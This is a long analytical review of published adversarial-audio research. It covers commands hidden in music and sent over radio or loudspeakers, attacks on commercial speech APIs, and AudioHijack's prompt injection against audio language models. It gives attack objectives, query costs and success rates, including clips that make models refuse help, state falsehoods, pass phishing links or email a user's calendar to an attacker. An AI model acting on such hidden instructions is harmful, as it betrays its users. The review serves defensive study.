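| Host audio | Phrase | Perturbation SNR | Loudspeaker | FM radio | Mean character errors, loudspeaker / FM |
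|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 11.9 dB | 60% | 50% | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Bach | open the door | 6.6 dB | 60% | 60% | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Bach | ok google | 4.2 dB | 80% | 70% | 0.6 / 0.9 |
| Owl City | hello world | 12.2 dB | 70% | 50% | 0.9 / 1.5 |
| Owl City | open the door | 14.6 dB | 90% | 100% | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Owl City | ok google | 8.7 dB | 90% | 70% | 0.6 / 0.9 |

The failed transcripts had only two to six wrong characters on average, calculated by dividing the mean number of character errors by the share of plays that failed. A language-understanding component that tolerates small errors might have acted on some of them.

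When Yakura and Sakuma accepted a 50 per cent success rate, the attack needed less perturbation, but the size of the reduction varied. For "hello world" in the Bach, the SNR rose by 2.6 dB, which cut the perturbation's power by about 45 per cent. In the Owl City song, it rose by only 0.4 dB, a cut of 9 per cent, so their statement that the lower success rate allowed much less perturbation in every case overstates the reduction for that song.

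They also reverse one comparison, writing that the clips built on Bach had the higher SNRs. In the table, Owl City has the higher figure for every phrase, by 0.3 dB for "hello world" and by 8 dB for "open the door". Their conclusion that the Owl City song needed less perturbation does agree with the table. They think that the singing supplies some of the speech sounds the phrase needs, as Yuan and colleagues had suggested, and that a solo cello supplies fewer. This is plausible, but one piece of each kind is too few to confirm it.

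"Ok google" was the hardest phrase in the Bach and in the Owl City song. In a shorter version of the paper, which has no radio test, the search for an attack using this phrase failed, and DeepSpeech mostly transcribed the audio as "oh good". Yakura and Sakuma attribute this to the training data, in which "google" appears 23 times and "good" 2,367 times, so DeepSpeech's language model favours the more common word. An assistant's own recogniser was presumably trained on far more examples of its wake word, so this protection would be weak on a real product.

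When Yakura and Sakuma left the room responses out of the search, the perturbation had to be louder than the music, as the previous section described. They ran that test only by loudspeaker, so it can't confirm their suggestion that the added noise also helps a clip withstand FM hiss.

The paper compares its SNRs favourably with CommanderSong's, which were all below 2 dB over the air. Some of that advantage must come from using shorter phrases, because hiding two or three words in a song requires changing it less than hiding a command of ten or twelve.

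Yakura and Sakuma give the transmission frequency in their radio test as 180.0 MHz. This may be a misprint, because FM broadcasting ends at 108 MHz and an ordinary radio can't tune any higher. The frequency would make little difference to the sound from the receiver, so the comparison with the loudspeaker holds either way.

### How much ten plays can establish

Ten plays are too few to measure a clip's success rate precisely. A clip that truly worked 69 per cent of the time would still succeed on every play in about one set of ten in 40 (0.69^10 ≈ 0.025), so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for ten successes in ten runs from 69 to 100 per cent. Five successes in ten are compatible with any true rate from 19 to 81 per cent. A gap of one or two plays between the loudspeaker and FM columns is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

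Pooling the six rows gives a somewhat more precise comparison. The attack succeeded in 45 of 60 plays (75 per cent) through the loudspeaker and 40 of 60 (67 per cent) over FM. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 25 points in the loudspeaker's favour to 8 points in FM's favour, so FM may not lower the success rate at all, or may lower it by as much as 25 points. The true uncertainty is wider still, because the interval treats the plays as independent, and ten plays of one file in one room share the same conditions.

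Yakura and Sakuma's method of choosing clips may also have inflated their success rates. They tried many versions and reported the faintest that passed a threshold, but they used the same plays to select a version and to calculate its published score. A version that passed by luck would therefore get a score that was too high. Suppose a version truly works 90 per cent of the time by either route. It has a 12 per cent chance of scoring ten out of ten by both, so among 20 such versions at least one very probably will, and it would be reported as 100 per cent successful. At the lower threshold, a version with a true rate of 35 per cent has about one chance in 16 of reaching five out of ten by both routes, so a few would pass if dozens were tried.

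The rates are thus probably somewhat inflated, but the bias is unlikely to account for the whole effect. As the search went on, the perturbation grew stronger and the transcripts drew closer to the target phrase, so the versions on either side of a chosen one probably had similar success rates. A lucky choice might add 10 or 20 percentage points to a rate, but it would hardly raise one from near zero to 100%. Playing the chosen clips another 50 times would have shown how large the bias was. It affects the comparison between the routes less than the rates themselves, because every version had to pass by both routes.

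### Why FM did about as well as the loudspeaker

A good FM link should add little more than a slight hiss, as explained in the previous section. With a strong signal, the music is typically at least roughly 50 dB above the hiss, so a perturbation 12 dB below the music is still at least 38 dB above the hiss. If the radio plays in a room where the background noise is 25 dB below the music, the same perturbation is only 13 dB above that noise, even before accounting for echoes, so a clip with enough margin for the room has far more than it needs for the FM link.

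Poor reception would shrink the perturbation's margin over the hiss. If the music on a weak station were only 15 dB above the hiss, the perturbation would be 3 dB above it, and a listener could still enjoy the song. Neither team reports a test at the edge of a transmitter's range. Both teams broadcast their clips themselves, and neither describes the automatic level control that a commercial station would apply.

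A broadcaster can tolerate failures in some homes, and may be able to reduce them. Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide the same short command several times in one song. If each repetition had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 94 per cent of the time. In practice, if the first repetition fails in a room, the rest often will too, so the gain would be smaller. Only devices that run the targeted recogniser, or one to which the attack transfers, are at risk. Yakura and Sakuma targeted DeepSpeech, which people listening to a music station were unlikely to have at home.

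### What people noticed

Both teams recruited listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Yuan and colleagues had 204 people judge 26 clips of about 20 seconds each, with the command in the middle four or five seconds. In the clips made for direct input, an average of 15 per cent of listeners noticed something abnormal when the host audio was soft music, and 23 to 28 per cent when it was rap, pop or rock. Knowing the song didn't obviously help listeners notice a problem. Only 14 per cent noticed anything wrong with "Lose Yourself", which three-quarters had heard before, compared with 41 per cent for "Gold", which 14 per cent had heard.

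The playback clips had a much stronger perturbation, and 65 per cent of listeners thought they sounded abnormal. Forty per cent thought that the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio, 2.2 per cent thought that it came from the recording itself, and fewer than 1 per cent thought that they heard words besides the lyrics. (Yakura and Sakuma misread the 2.2 per cent as people who realised that the lyrics had changed.) Nobody identified any word of a command. These results favour an attacker who uses radio, because people expect a radio to hiss and so have an innocent explanation for the noise.

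Yakura and Sakuma tested fewer people but asked them harder questions. They played each of their six perfect-scoring clips three times to 25 listeners. Depending on the clip, 32 to 56 per cent noticed something abnormal, which they compared to birds in the background or a bad phone connection. Nobody made out the phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. The researchers then gave the listeners eight phrases to choose from. Across the six clips, 46 answers named a phrase and six of those (13 per cent) were right, close to the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing.

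Listeners may be more likely to make out the hidden command when the perturbation is louder. The shorter version of the paper includes an "open the door" clip at −2.7 dB, where the perturbation had nearly twice the power of the music. Seven of the clip's 25 listeners named a phrase, and three of them were right. This is a tiny sample, but the result is in the expected direction.

The finding that nobody recognised the command is also less certain than it looks. By the same calculation as before, none out of 204 is compatible with up to 1.8 per cent of people recognising it, and none out of 25 with up to 14 per cent. Even 1.8 per cent of a popular station's listeners would be enough to produce complaints. Neither team reports how many people would call an untouched clip abnormal, so some of the 65 per cent may have been reacting to a poor recording or to the question itself. The demonstration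 page for *Devil's Whisper*, a later attack by a team that overlaps with CommanderSong's, warns that the hidden commands are easier to understand once a listener knows what they are. People who read the captions before playing the published clips will therefore find the attack more obvious than listeners did in the tests.

### Broadcast tests since then

Researchers do not appear to have published any later test of adversarial audio over broadcast radio against a current assistant. *Manipulating Users' Trust on Amazon Echo* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest test, which used plainly spoken commands. A radio played "Echo, turn on the light", and an Amazon Echo in the room obeyed. The Echo responded up to 7 metres from the radio and, in a similar test, up to 8 metres from a television. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one used a finished product that had to detect its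 wake word and then act, but anyone at home would have heard the command. The researchers suggest that CommanderSong clips could be broadcast the same way, but they report no attempt to do so.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, described a driver whose phone takes a false navigation command from a song on FM radio. In their tests, they played their clips to commercial devices through a loudspeaker. They counted a clip as successful if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays, a minimum rate of about 7 per cent. That could be enough for a song that reaches thousands of cars, but a clip that only just met this standard would have fallen far short of Yakura and Sakuma's.

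Work on audio language models has used only files and loudspeakers. Chen and colleagues sent their 2026 attack on commercial voice agents through an API. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), a laptop played the sound, an iPhone 15 recorded it, and the recording went to the model Qwen2-Audio. An earlier experiment used an iPhone 6S in much the same way, in place of an assistant that ran Kaldi. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also uses smartphones to re-record audio from a loudspeaker indoors. Adding a radio to either of the recent setups would be a small change.

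## Direct file input to commercial services and audio language models

No room or radio link can distort an attack delivered as a file, and by 2018 such attacks could make an open recogniser transcribe almost anything. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. They altered the recordings until DeepSpeech transcribed the chosen phrase exactly in all 1,000 cases.

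On average, the loudest sample of the perturbation was 31 dB below the loudest sample of the recording, or about a thirty-fifth of its size. This measure compares peaks, whereas perturbation SNR compares average power. Each extra character in the target phrase raised the perturbation's peak by about 0.1 dB. Classical music needed four times as many optimisation steps as speech and a louder perturbation, at −20 dB. Hiding speech was easier, since a perturbation more than 45 dB below the recording made DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

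Carlini and Wagner could see inside the model, and their loss function depends on that. For every fiftieth of a second, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each character. Many character sequences collapse into the same phrase once the decoder removes repeats and blanks, so the loss adds up the probabilities of all of them:

ℓ( *x* + *δ*, *y* ) = −log Σ_π Π_i *p*_i( π_i )

Here π runs over the sequences that collapse into the target *y*, and *p*_i( π_i ) is the probability of the sequence's character in frame *i*. The loss falls smoothly as the sound approaches the target, long before the transcript changes, so a program can compute which way to adjust *δ*.

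Carlini and Wagner write that the resulting files "do not remain adversarial after being played over-the-air" and so pose a limited threat in the real world. Even without playback, adding random noise too slight to affect ordinary recordings made the files fail. The researchers could make versions that tolerated such noise or MP3 compression, but only by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder for noise and 15 dB louder for MP3.

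They left open whether an attack made on DeepSpeech would work on another recogniser. In *KENKU*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) later tested the method on the speech services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK. It succeeded every time on DeepSpeech, but none of the ten commands worked on any of the five services.

### Attacking a service that returns only text

A commercial speech service accepts a file and returns a transcript. Some services used to return a confidence score as well, and the supposedly black-box attacks of the time depended on such scores, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) points out. Services have since begun to withhold them. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, write the objective that remains as

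*L*(*δ*) = ‖*δ*‖ if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*, and ∞ otherwise

The attacker no longer has a measure that improves smoothly as the audio gets closer to working. A partly correct transcript gives a hint, but otherwise an attempt that nearly worked gets the same score as one that was far off.

An attacker can get round this by starting with a recording of the spoken command, which the service already transcribes correctly, and gradually making it more like a song. After each change, the attacker sends the result to the service and keeps the change only if the transcript is still the command. OCCAM, the attack in the 2021 paper, searches in roughly this way. Cheng and colleagues say it needs around 30,000 queries for one example. They also cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service, so one example would cost about $120.

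Alternatively, the attacker can build a surrogate, a local model that imitates the service. *Devil's Whisper* sent speech recordings to the service, trained a local recogniser on the returned transcripts, and mounted a white-box attack on that recogniser, relying on the resulting adversarial audio to transfer to the service. According to Wu and colleagues, this took about 1,500 queries and five hours of training to cover ten commands on one service.

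Researchers have kept trying to reduce the number of queries. *PhantomSound* (2023) criticises earlier methods for the time and money their queries consume. The attack in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* is meant to need no queries.

### KENKU: giving a song the features of a command

Wu and colleagues found a method that needs neither a surrogate nor thousands of queries. They had Google's text-to-speech service speak the command and computed its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a common version of the features that recognisers extract from each frame. Then they altered a song until its MFCCs came close to those of the command:

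minimise over *δ*:  ‖ MFCC(*x* + *δ*) − MFCC(command) ‖ + *λ* · ‖*δ*‖

All of this runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker queries the service only to choose *λ*, which balances success against audibility, and to check the finished clip. The researchers searched for *λ* by repeatedly halving the range from 10 to 100. This takes about seven steps, so testing ten commands at each step might take 70 queries. The same value can then be used for every command on that service. A clip took about 30 seconds to make, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for the earlier methods they tested.

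In 2023 they tried four methods on the same ten commands, all hidden in music:

| Method | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Tencent | iFLYTEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| *Devil's Whisper* | 9/10 | 9/10 | 4/10 | 7/10 | 6/10 |
| NI-OCCAM | 4/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| KENKU | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the other attacks. NI-OCCAM, a relative of OCCAM that sends no queries while computing a clip, was built for loudspeaker playback, and *Devil's Whisper* had to work without the confidence scores it originally used. The scores also count a command as a success if at least one clip carrying it produced exactly the right text. In a larger and more convincing test, with settings fixed in advance, Wu and colleagues tried 60 commands on each service and succeeded in 296 of 300 cases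 (98.7 per cent).

Unlike Carlini and Wagner's method, KENKU transfers. It attacks feature extraction, and Abdullah and colleagues had exempted such attacks from their finding that audio attacks rarely transfer. KENKU also worked for all ten commands on four open recognisers, including one that uses a neural network in place of hand-coded features. It probably transfers because the altered song contains a faint imitation of the spoken command, which any recogniser good at picking speech out of music will detect.

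The listening test is consistent with that explanation. Fifty native English speakers judged each clip. For KENKU's songs, 44 per cent of answers were "normal", 39.6 per cent "noisy" and 16.4 per cent that someone was talking. For untouched songs, the figures were 83.2, 15.4 and 1.4 per cent. Listeners were therefore about twelve times as likely to report someone talking in KENKU's songs, although only 3.2 per cent could identify the command within two plays. They found fault with even the untouched songs about one time in six, a baseline that the 2018 listening tests lacked.

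KENKU can also distort the spoken command into something closer to noise, without using a song. These clips also worked against all five services, but about 70 per cent of listeners understood them within two plays, so they hardly count as adversarial audio.

### ALIF: garbled speech on a small query budget

Cheng and colleagues also made distorted speech, using a method that keeps the number of queries low. A text-to-speech system first converts written words into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then converts the embedding into sound. Cheng and colleagues add the perturbation to the embedding. They reason that the embedding represents linguistic content, much as the later stages of a recogniser do, so changing it affects the transcript more directly than changing the waveform. The program makes the sound as unlike normal speech as it can while the service still returns the right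 text. It also weakens or removes low frequencies and adds noise, depending on the settings.

The tests covered ten commands and two sentences on services from Amazon, Microsoft Azure, iFLYTEK and Tencent. With the best settings, the attack worked for 46 of the 48 combinations of phrase and service (95.8 per cent), using about 35 queries per clip on average and never more than 50. The average success rate across all seven settings was about 91 per cent. A variant that sends the service only one query, to check the finished clip, succeeded about a third of the time.

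At the Google price that Cheng and colleagues cite, 35 queries would cost 14 cents. But they made ten clips for each phrase and kept the best, so a phrase may have taken closer to 350 queries, or $1.40. Their claim to have cut queries by 97.7 per cent has a similar weakness, because it assumes that *Devil's Whisper* needs 1,500 queries for each example. If those queries cover ten commands, as Wu and colleagues say, *Devil's Whisper* needs about 150 per command, and ALIF may not need fewer. Either way, a few dollars is no obstacle to an attacker. To make a difference, quotas and query monitoring would have to catch an attack of only a few hundred requests.

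Updates to the service can also make a finished clip useless. Cheng and colleagues saved clips that worked on 1 October 2022 and retested them three months later. All of the Amazon clips still worked, as did 94 per cent on Tencent, 92 per cent on Azure and 74 per cent on iFLYTEK.

Their listening test had 20 volunteers, only five of them native English speakers. On a scale from 0 (incomprehensible) to 4 (completely understandable), the average score was 1.0 overall and 1.7 among native speakers. When the volunteers transcribed the clips, the word error rate was 88 per cent for non-native speakers and 55 per cent for native speakers. The overall average therefore overstates how well the clips would hide a command in an English-speaking home.

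These tests are now at least three years old, and the services have changed, but researchers were still attacking such services in 2026. *Hearing Without Noticing?* tested commands hidden in music on five commercial speech APIs and three widely used voice assistants. The team concentrated on concealment, using an algorithm to select suitable music, because it thinks minimising the perturbation has not made black-box attacks stealthy enough in the physical world.

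### EvilHarmony and two companies' responses

*EvilHarmony* is another black-box attack designed to be hard to notice. Its makers tested it on six speech services, and their demonstration page shows transcripts, including ten from Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. Several are clear commands, such as "Turn on the light" and "Send a message". Others are only close to a command, such as "To make it a warmer" and "You can open the door, You call it for living". The attack's success rate would depend heavily on whether these near misses count. The confidence score field is empty in every Aliyun result, so the service returned only text.

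The researchers reported the problem to the vendors and sent them examples. Google's abuse-reporting panel classed it as a high-impact abuse method and paid the researchers $5,000. Microsoft's security team rated it low severity and passed it to the group that maintains the product.

The companies may have judged the attack by different criteria. Google's programme rewards people for showing how someone could misuse a product. A severity rating measures how much damage a flaw does, which is little if the attacker only gets back a wrong transcript. The same attack can therefore count as both a high-impact method and a low-severity flaw. The demonstration page doesn't mention a fix from either company.

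### When the victim supplies the file

Cheng and colleagues used automatic subtitles to show how a doctored file can harm people other than the attacker. An attacker adds garbled audio to a video, and the subtitling service transcribes it as offensive text. Viewers hear a stutter that they might blame on a poor connection. In their tests, almost half of the clips that had worked on the Amazon, Microsoft and iFLYTEK speech services also worked on the same companies' subtitling tools.

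Attacks on audio language models can do more harm because these models can act on what they receive. AudioHijack, a 2026 auditory prompt injection attack by Chen and colleagues, hides an instruction in a recording that the user submits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had demonstrated the idea in 2023, but on only two models and with perturbations that people could easily hear.

The objective borrows the averaging that Yakura and Sakuma applied to rooms, but averages over many possible user requests, *c*:

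minimise over *x̂*:  E[ ℓ( *g*(*x̂*, *c*), *y* ) ] + *α* · ‖ *x̂* − *h*₀ ∗ *x* ‖ + *β* · max( *κ* − *A*, 0 )

In this formula, *g* is the audio language model, *x̂* is the altered recording and *y* is the response the attacker wants. The second term keeps *x̂* close to *h*₀ ∗ *x*, the original recording with the echoes of a real room added. The third term adds a penalty when *A*, the attention the model gives the recording, falls below *κ*. Attention is the set of weights inside the model that control how much each part of the input affects the next word. Without the third term, the user's own request tends to override the attack.

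The program cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and passes each piece through its own short echo-like filter, instead of adding a signal to the recording. It adjusts the filters until the model gives the wanted response.

Models that convert sound into discrete tokens present a further difficulty. The tokeniser matches each short piece of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list, and a tiny change to the sound usually leaves both the match and the loss unchanged. The loss therefore gives no indication of how to adjust the sound. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the adjustment with a weighted mixture of entries, which does respond to small changes, instead of the single nearest entry.

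### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, Voxtral-Mini and Phi-4-Multimodal. They computed each 15-second clip using 100 user requests, then tested it with 100 others. Some requests were typed and some were spoken.

The target behaviours fell into six categories: claiming not to be able to hear the audio, refusing to help, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona (such as a pirate) and misusing a tool. Three other language models judged whether the first five behaviours had occurred. Tool misuse counted only if the model made a valid call with the right arguments.

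Average success ranged from 79 to 96 per cent in the tool tests, which covered only the three models that support tools, and from 84 to 94 per cent in the other five categories, which covered all 13 models. SpeechGPT was an exception, at 15 to 42 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves the attack little room for fine adjustment. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300.

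One tool test required the model to list the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. The attack worked in 95 per cent of attempts on Ultravox but only 59 per cent on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. This request for confirmation stopped many of the attempts, although it had not been added as a defence for the test.

Training on many requests made the clips much more reliable. When the researchers computed a clip for Voxtral-Mini using a single pair of requests, it succeeded on unseen requests between 18 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the behaviour and on whether they included the attention term. When they used many requests, the success rate was above 77 per cent in every case.

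The attack works less often in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, altering a 15-second passage worked 97 per cent of the time in a one-minute clip and 58 per cent in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89 per cent. An attacker could therefore probably hide an instruction in a podcast or a recorded meeting by changing a small part of it, although the test covered only one behaviour, in which the model claims that the audio is empty.

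### Attacks on Microsoft's and Mistral's agents

AudioHijack needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, so Chen and colleagues generated adversarial clips using models that Microsoft and Mistral have published. They then sent the clips to the commercial versions through their APIs. For each behaviour, they used 50 trials that had already succeeded on their own computers.

| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
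|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures are higher than an attacker would get with an untested clip, because the researchers had already discarded the clips that failed locally. On the local copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, tool misuse worked about 85 per cent of the time. If none of the remaining 15 per cent would have worked on the commercial version, the success rate for an untested clip falls from 58 to about 50 per cent. The difference matters little in practice, since an attacker can also test clips locally and discard the failures.

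The last column is a harder test of transfer. Voxtral-Small and Voxtral-Mini use the same audio encoder, which converts sound into numbers, but different language models. Simple behaviours still transferred more than half the time, while an exact web address rarely did. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between families of models remains inadequate. They did not test assistants such as ChatGPT's voice mode or Gemini Live, whose models are not public, and their results are weak evidence of how those assistants would respond.

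### Would anyone hear it?

Chen and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they relied on computed measures and did not test human listeners. They calculated a perturbation SNR of 28.6 to 30.1 dB, depending on whether the host audio was speech, other sounds or music. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard algorithm for predicting speech quality, which has a maximum score of about 4.5, while speech altered by an ordinary additive attack scored 2.23.

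AudioHijack calculated its SNR of about 29 dB by comparing each altered clip with a version of the original that already had echoes added. The figure therefore measures how far the clip departs from an ordinary echoing recording and leaves out the echo itself. Someone who had heard the original might well notice the echo, but most users will not have heard it. A listening test like KENKU's could have been useful here, because mixing altered clips with genuinely echoing ones would show whether people can tell them apart.

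### Microsoft's reply

Chen and colleagues fed all their clips to the models as files, without using a loudspeaker or microphone. Futurism's report of the attack, which drew on an interview in IEEE Spectrum, opened with a scenario they did not test, in which a YouTube video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker.

Microsoft told IEEE Spectrum that the study examined "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It said that in practice developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding protection. Mistral did not respond.

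Microsoft's description of the tests is fair. Chen and colleagues call their targets production-grade voice agents, but they sent the audio to the models through an API, not through a finished application. They also supplied the tool definitions themselves, for searching the web, downloading a file, listing the calendar and sending an email. They acknowledge in their paper that they did not examine integrated platforms or devices.

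The reply is more reassuring for some routes than for others. For a smart speaker in a kitchen, the stages missing from the API test could easily defeat the attack. For an application that lets people upload recordings, the test is close to real use, because the application would pass the same file to the same model. The developer would have to add any protection, such as a confirmation step before an email goes out. Microsoft offers help with such measures, but developers don't have to use it.

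### From a file to a device in a home

A successful file attack shows that a model will produce the attacker's text, or take the attacker's action, when the clip arrives intact. For uploaded recordings, subtitles and media that an agent fetches, that is most of what an attacker needs. For a device that listens through a microphone, it is only a first step, and KENKU gives some idea of how much the success rate can fall from there.

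Wu and colleagues played their 60 song-based commands from a laptop to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on an iPhone 12 in a small, quiet room. They pressed a button instead of saying the wake word and played each command up to three times. The average success rate was 56 per cent at 10 centimetres and 13 per cent at one metre. The same attack had succeeded in 98.7 per cent of cases when the audio was submitted as a file.

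The drop from 98.7 to 56 per cent may be partly due to the phone assistants using different recognisers from the cloud services. The phone, the assistants and the commands stayed the same for the drop from 56 to 13 per cent, so the extra 90 centimetres of distance must account for nearly all of it.

Cheng and colleagues also raised ALIF's maximum from 50 queries per clip to 400 for clips meant to survive playback, because they had to check every candidate both with and without added noise.

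AudioHijack has not been tested this way, but the earlier signal model gives a rough prediction. The part of the clip that carries the attack is about 29 dB below the host audio. If the background noise in a room is 25 dB below the host audio, the attack is 4 dB below the noise. The room would also add echoes, which the attacker's program did not account for because it averaged only over user requests. An attacker could average over rooms too, as Yakura and Sakuma did, but the alteration would probably have to be much easier to hear.

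## Loudspeaker tests in rooms and on commercial devices

Researchers test loudspeaker playback in two ways, and the two sets of results should be treated separately. In a recorded-playback test, a loudspeaker plays the clip, a microphone or phone records it, and the researchers submit the recording to a recogniser of their choice. The sound crosses a real room, but no wake-word detector has to respond, and the recording skips a smart speaker's echo canceller and noise suppression. In a live-product test, researchers play the clip to a working assistant and watch what it does. Every stage of the product can stop the attack, and researchers often can't tell which one did.

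A phone named in a paper may have only recorded the sound, or it may have run the assistant being tested. *CommanderSong* used an iPhone 6S only to record, while the KENKU tests ran Siri and the other assistants on an iPhone 12.

### Imperio in real rooms

Schönherr and colleagues made unusually detailed recorded-playback measurements for Imperio, their 2020 attack on Kaldi. They knew all of Kaldi's parameters. They worked in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres with adjustable acoustics and placed the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. For each setting they computed 20 clips, discarded any that were too distorted to play, and played the rest five times each.

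The table gives the number of clips from which Kaldi transcribed the whole command correctly. The word error rate, in brackets, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the command. The columns show the length of the echoes that the attack simulated when computing the clips.

| Reverberation time of the room | 32 ms of echoes | 64 ms of echoes | 512 ms of echoes |
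|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 5 of 20 (42%) | 5 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 20 (33%) |
| 0.51 s | 1 of 20 (69%) | 2 of 20 (56%) | 2 of 20 (42%) |
| 0.65 s | 0 of 20 (92%) | 0 of 20 (88%) | 2 of 20 (69%) |

Simulating longer echoes reduced word errors in every row, and in the most reverberant setting only the longer simulation produced any complete commands. Simulating longer echoes also made the attack more audible. The perturbation typically had about half the power of the host audio (3.2 dB) with 512 ms of echoes, and about a sixth (7.6 dB) with 32 ms.

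The best result, five clips in 20, probably overstates how often a single play would work, because each clip was played five times. If the researchers counted any clip that worked at least once, the five successful clips worked in between 5 and 25 of roughly 100 plays. Yakura and Sakuma's clips did far better, but the two researchers had played candidate clips in the test room during the search and kept the versions that worked there, whereas Imperio's clips were computed without access to the room.

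When Schönherr and colleagues limited the perturbation to sounds that people are unlikely to hear, only the version with the longest echoes produced any complete commands, again from two of 20 clips. With 32 ms of echoes, the attack worked with five clips that used speech as the host audio, one that used music and none that used birdsong, which suggests that commands are harder to hide in songs than in speech.

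The researchers also computed clips for the laboratory's dimensions and acoustics, and report that the general-purpose clips, computed for many rooms, "clearly" outperformed them. The general clips did have a lower word error rate, which for speech was 42 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the adapted clips. But across speech, music and birdsong, each version produced six complete commands from 60 clips. Knowing the room therefore gave the attacker no visible advantage.

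### Distance and obstacles

In the same laboratory, Schönherr and colleagues moved the microphone from 1 to 6 metres away. Word errors generally rose with distance, mostly in the first 2 metres. Beyond that, errors grew more slowly for the clips with hidden perturbations and fell for the others.

Room acoustics offer an explanation. Sound that travels directly from the loudspeaker loses 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the echoes have roughly the same strength everywhere in the room. At some distance the two are equal. For a loudspeaker that radiates evenly in all directions, a standard approximation is

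distance ≈ 0.057 · √( *V* / *T* )

where *V* is the room's volume in cubic metres and *T* its reverberation time in seconds. The laboratory's volume was about 157 m³ and its reverberation time 0.42 s, which gives 1.1 metres. A loudspeaker pointed at the microphone would push the figure out somewhat. Past that point the microphone records mostly echoes, and moving it further away changes the total level much less.

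The steepest losses should therefore occur close to the loudspeaker, which fits KENKU's sharp drop in success between 10 centimetres and 1 metre. Over that range the direct sound loses 20 dB, while the room noise stays the same.

In three ordinary rooms, Schönherr and colleagues then played clips computed with 512 ms of echoes, first with a clear path to the microphone and then with the path blocked. To block the path, they put the loudspeaker on the floor under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms, and outside the office with the door open.

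| Room | Reverberation time | Clear path | Blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 0.80 s | 2 of 20 (40%) at 2.9 m | 0 of 20 (71%) at 1.9 m |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 0.74 s | 1 of 20 (55%) at 1.9 m | 0 of 20 (62%) at 1.4 m |
| Office, 31 m² | 0.64 s | 1 of 20 (74%) at 3.7 m | 1 of 20 (83%) at 4.3 m |

The most reverberant room gave the fewest errors, so reverberation time is only a rough guide to how hard a room is to attack. Blocking the path between the loudspeaker and the microphone raised the errors in every room. In the lecture and meeting rooms, the hidden loudspeaker was also closer to the microphone than the visible one, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the obstacle. One clip played from outside the office still delivered its full command. That might be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can compute many clips in advance.

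*Metamorph*, the other well-known playback attack of 2020, targeted DeepSpeech. It used a database of measured room responses, whereas Imperio simulated its rooms. The two attacks are hard to rank because they differ in both recogniser and room model. Both required access to the recogniser's parameters.

### Garbled speech at thirty centimetres

In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distorted recordings of spoken commands until people struggled to understand them. They didn't need to know anything about the recogniser's parameters, because the distortions exploit the feature extraction that most recognisers share.

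Their most effective method cuts the recording into slices a few milliseconds long and plays each slice backwards. If *s*(*t*) is a slice and *S*(*f*) its frequency spectrum, then

| spectrum of *s*(−*t*) | = | *S*(*f*) |

Reversing a slice changes when each frequency peaks but not how strong it is. Feature extraction keeps the strengths and discards the timing within a frame, so the recogniser receives nearly the same features as before. People hear the jumps between the slices as harsh noise. The slices in the final clips were as short as 1 to 3.4 ms, so several fit into one 20 ms frame.

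Abdullah and colleagues put a loudspeaker on a conference table and a microphone about 30 centimetres away, then submitted the recordings to seven recognisers. They used four commands: "pay money", "run browser", "open the door" and "turn on the computer". For each command, they played the most distorted clip that had worked when submitted directly as a file. They counted an attempt as a failure if the recogniser got even one word wrong.

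Google's speech service, Microsoft's Bing speech service and a version of Kaldi transcribed all four commands. Houndify and IBM each transcribed three and Wit.ai transcribed two, for a total of 20 successes in 24 attempts. DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of its clips, but the researchers had picked these at random instead of choosing the most distorted.

This rate is far higher than Imperio's, partly because the microphone was ten times closer. The kind of signal probably matters more. All the sound in a garbled command carries the message, whereas Imperio's message depends on small changes to other audio. The drawback, as Schönherr and colleagues point out, is that people who know the target text can make it out in garbled clips.

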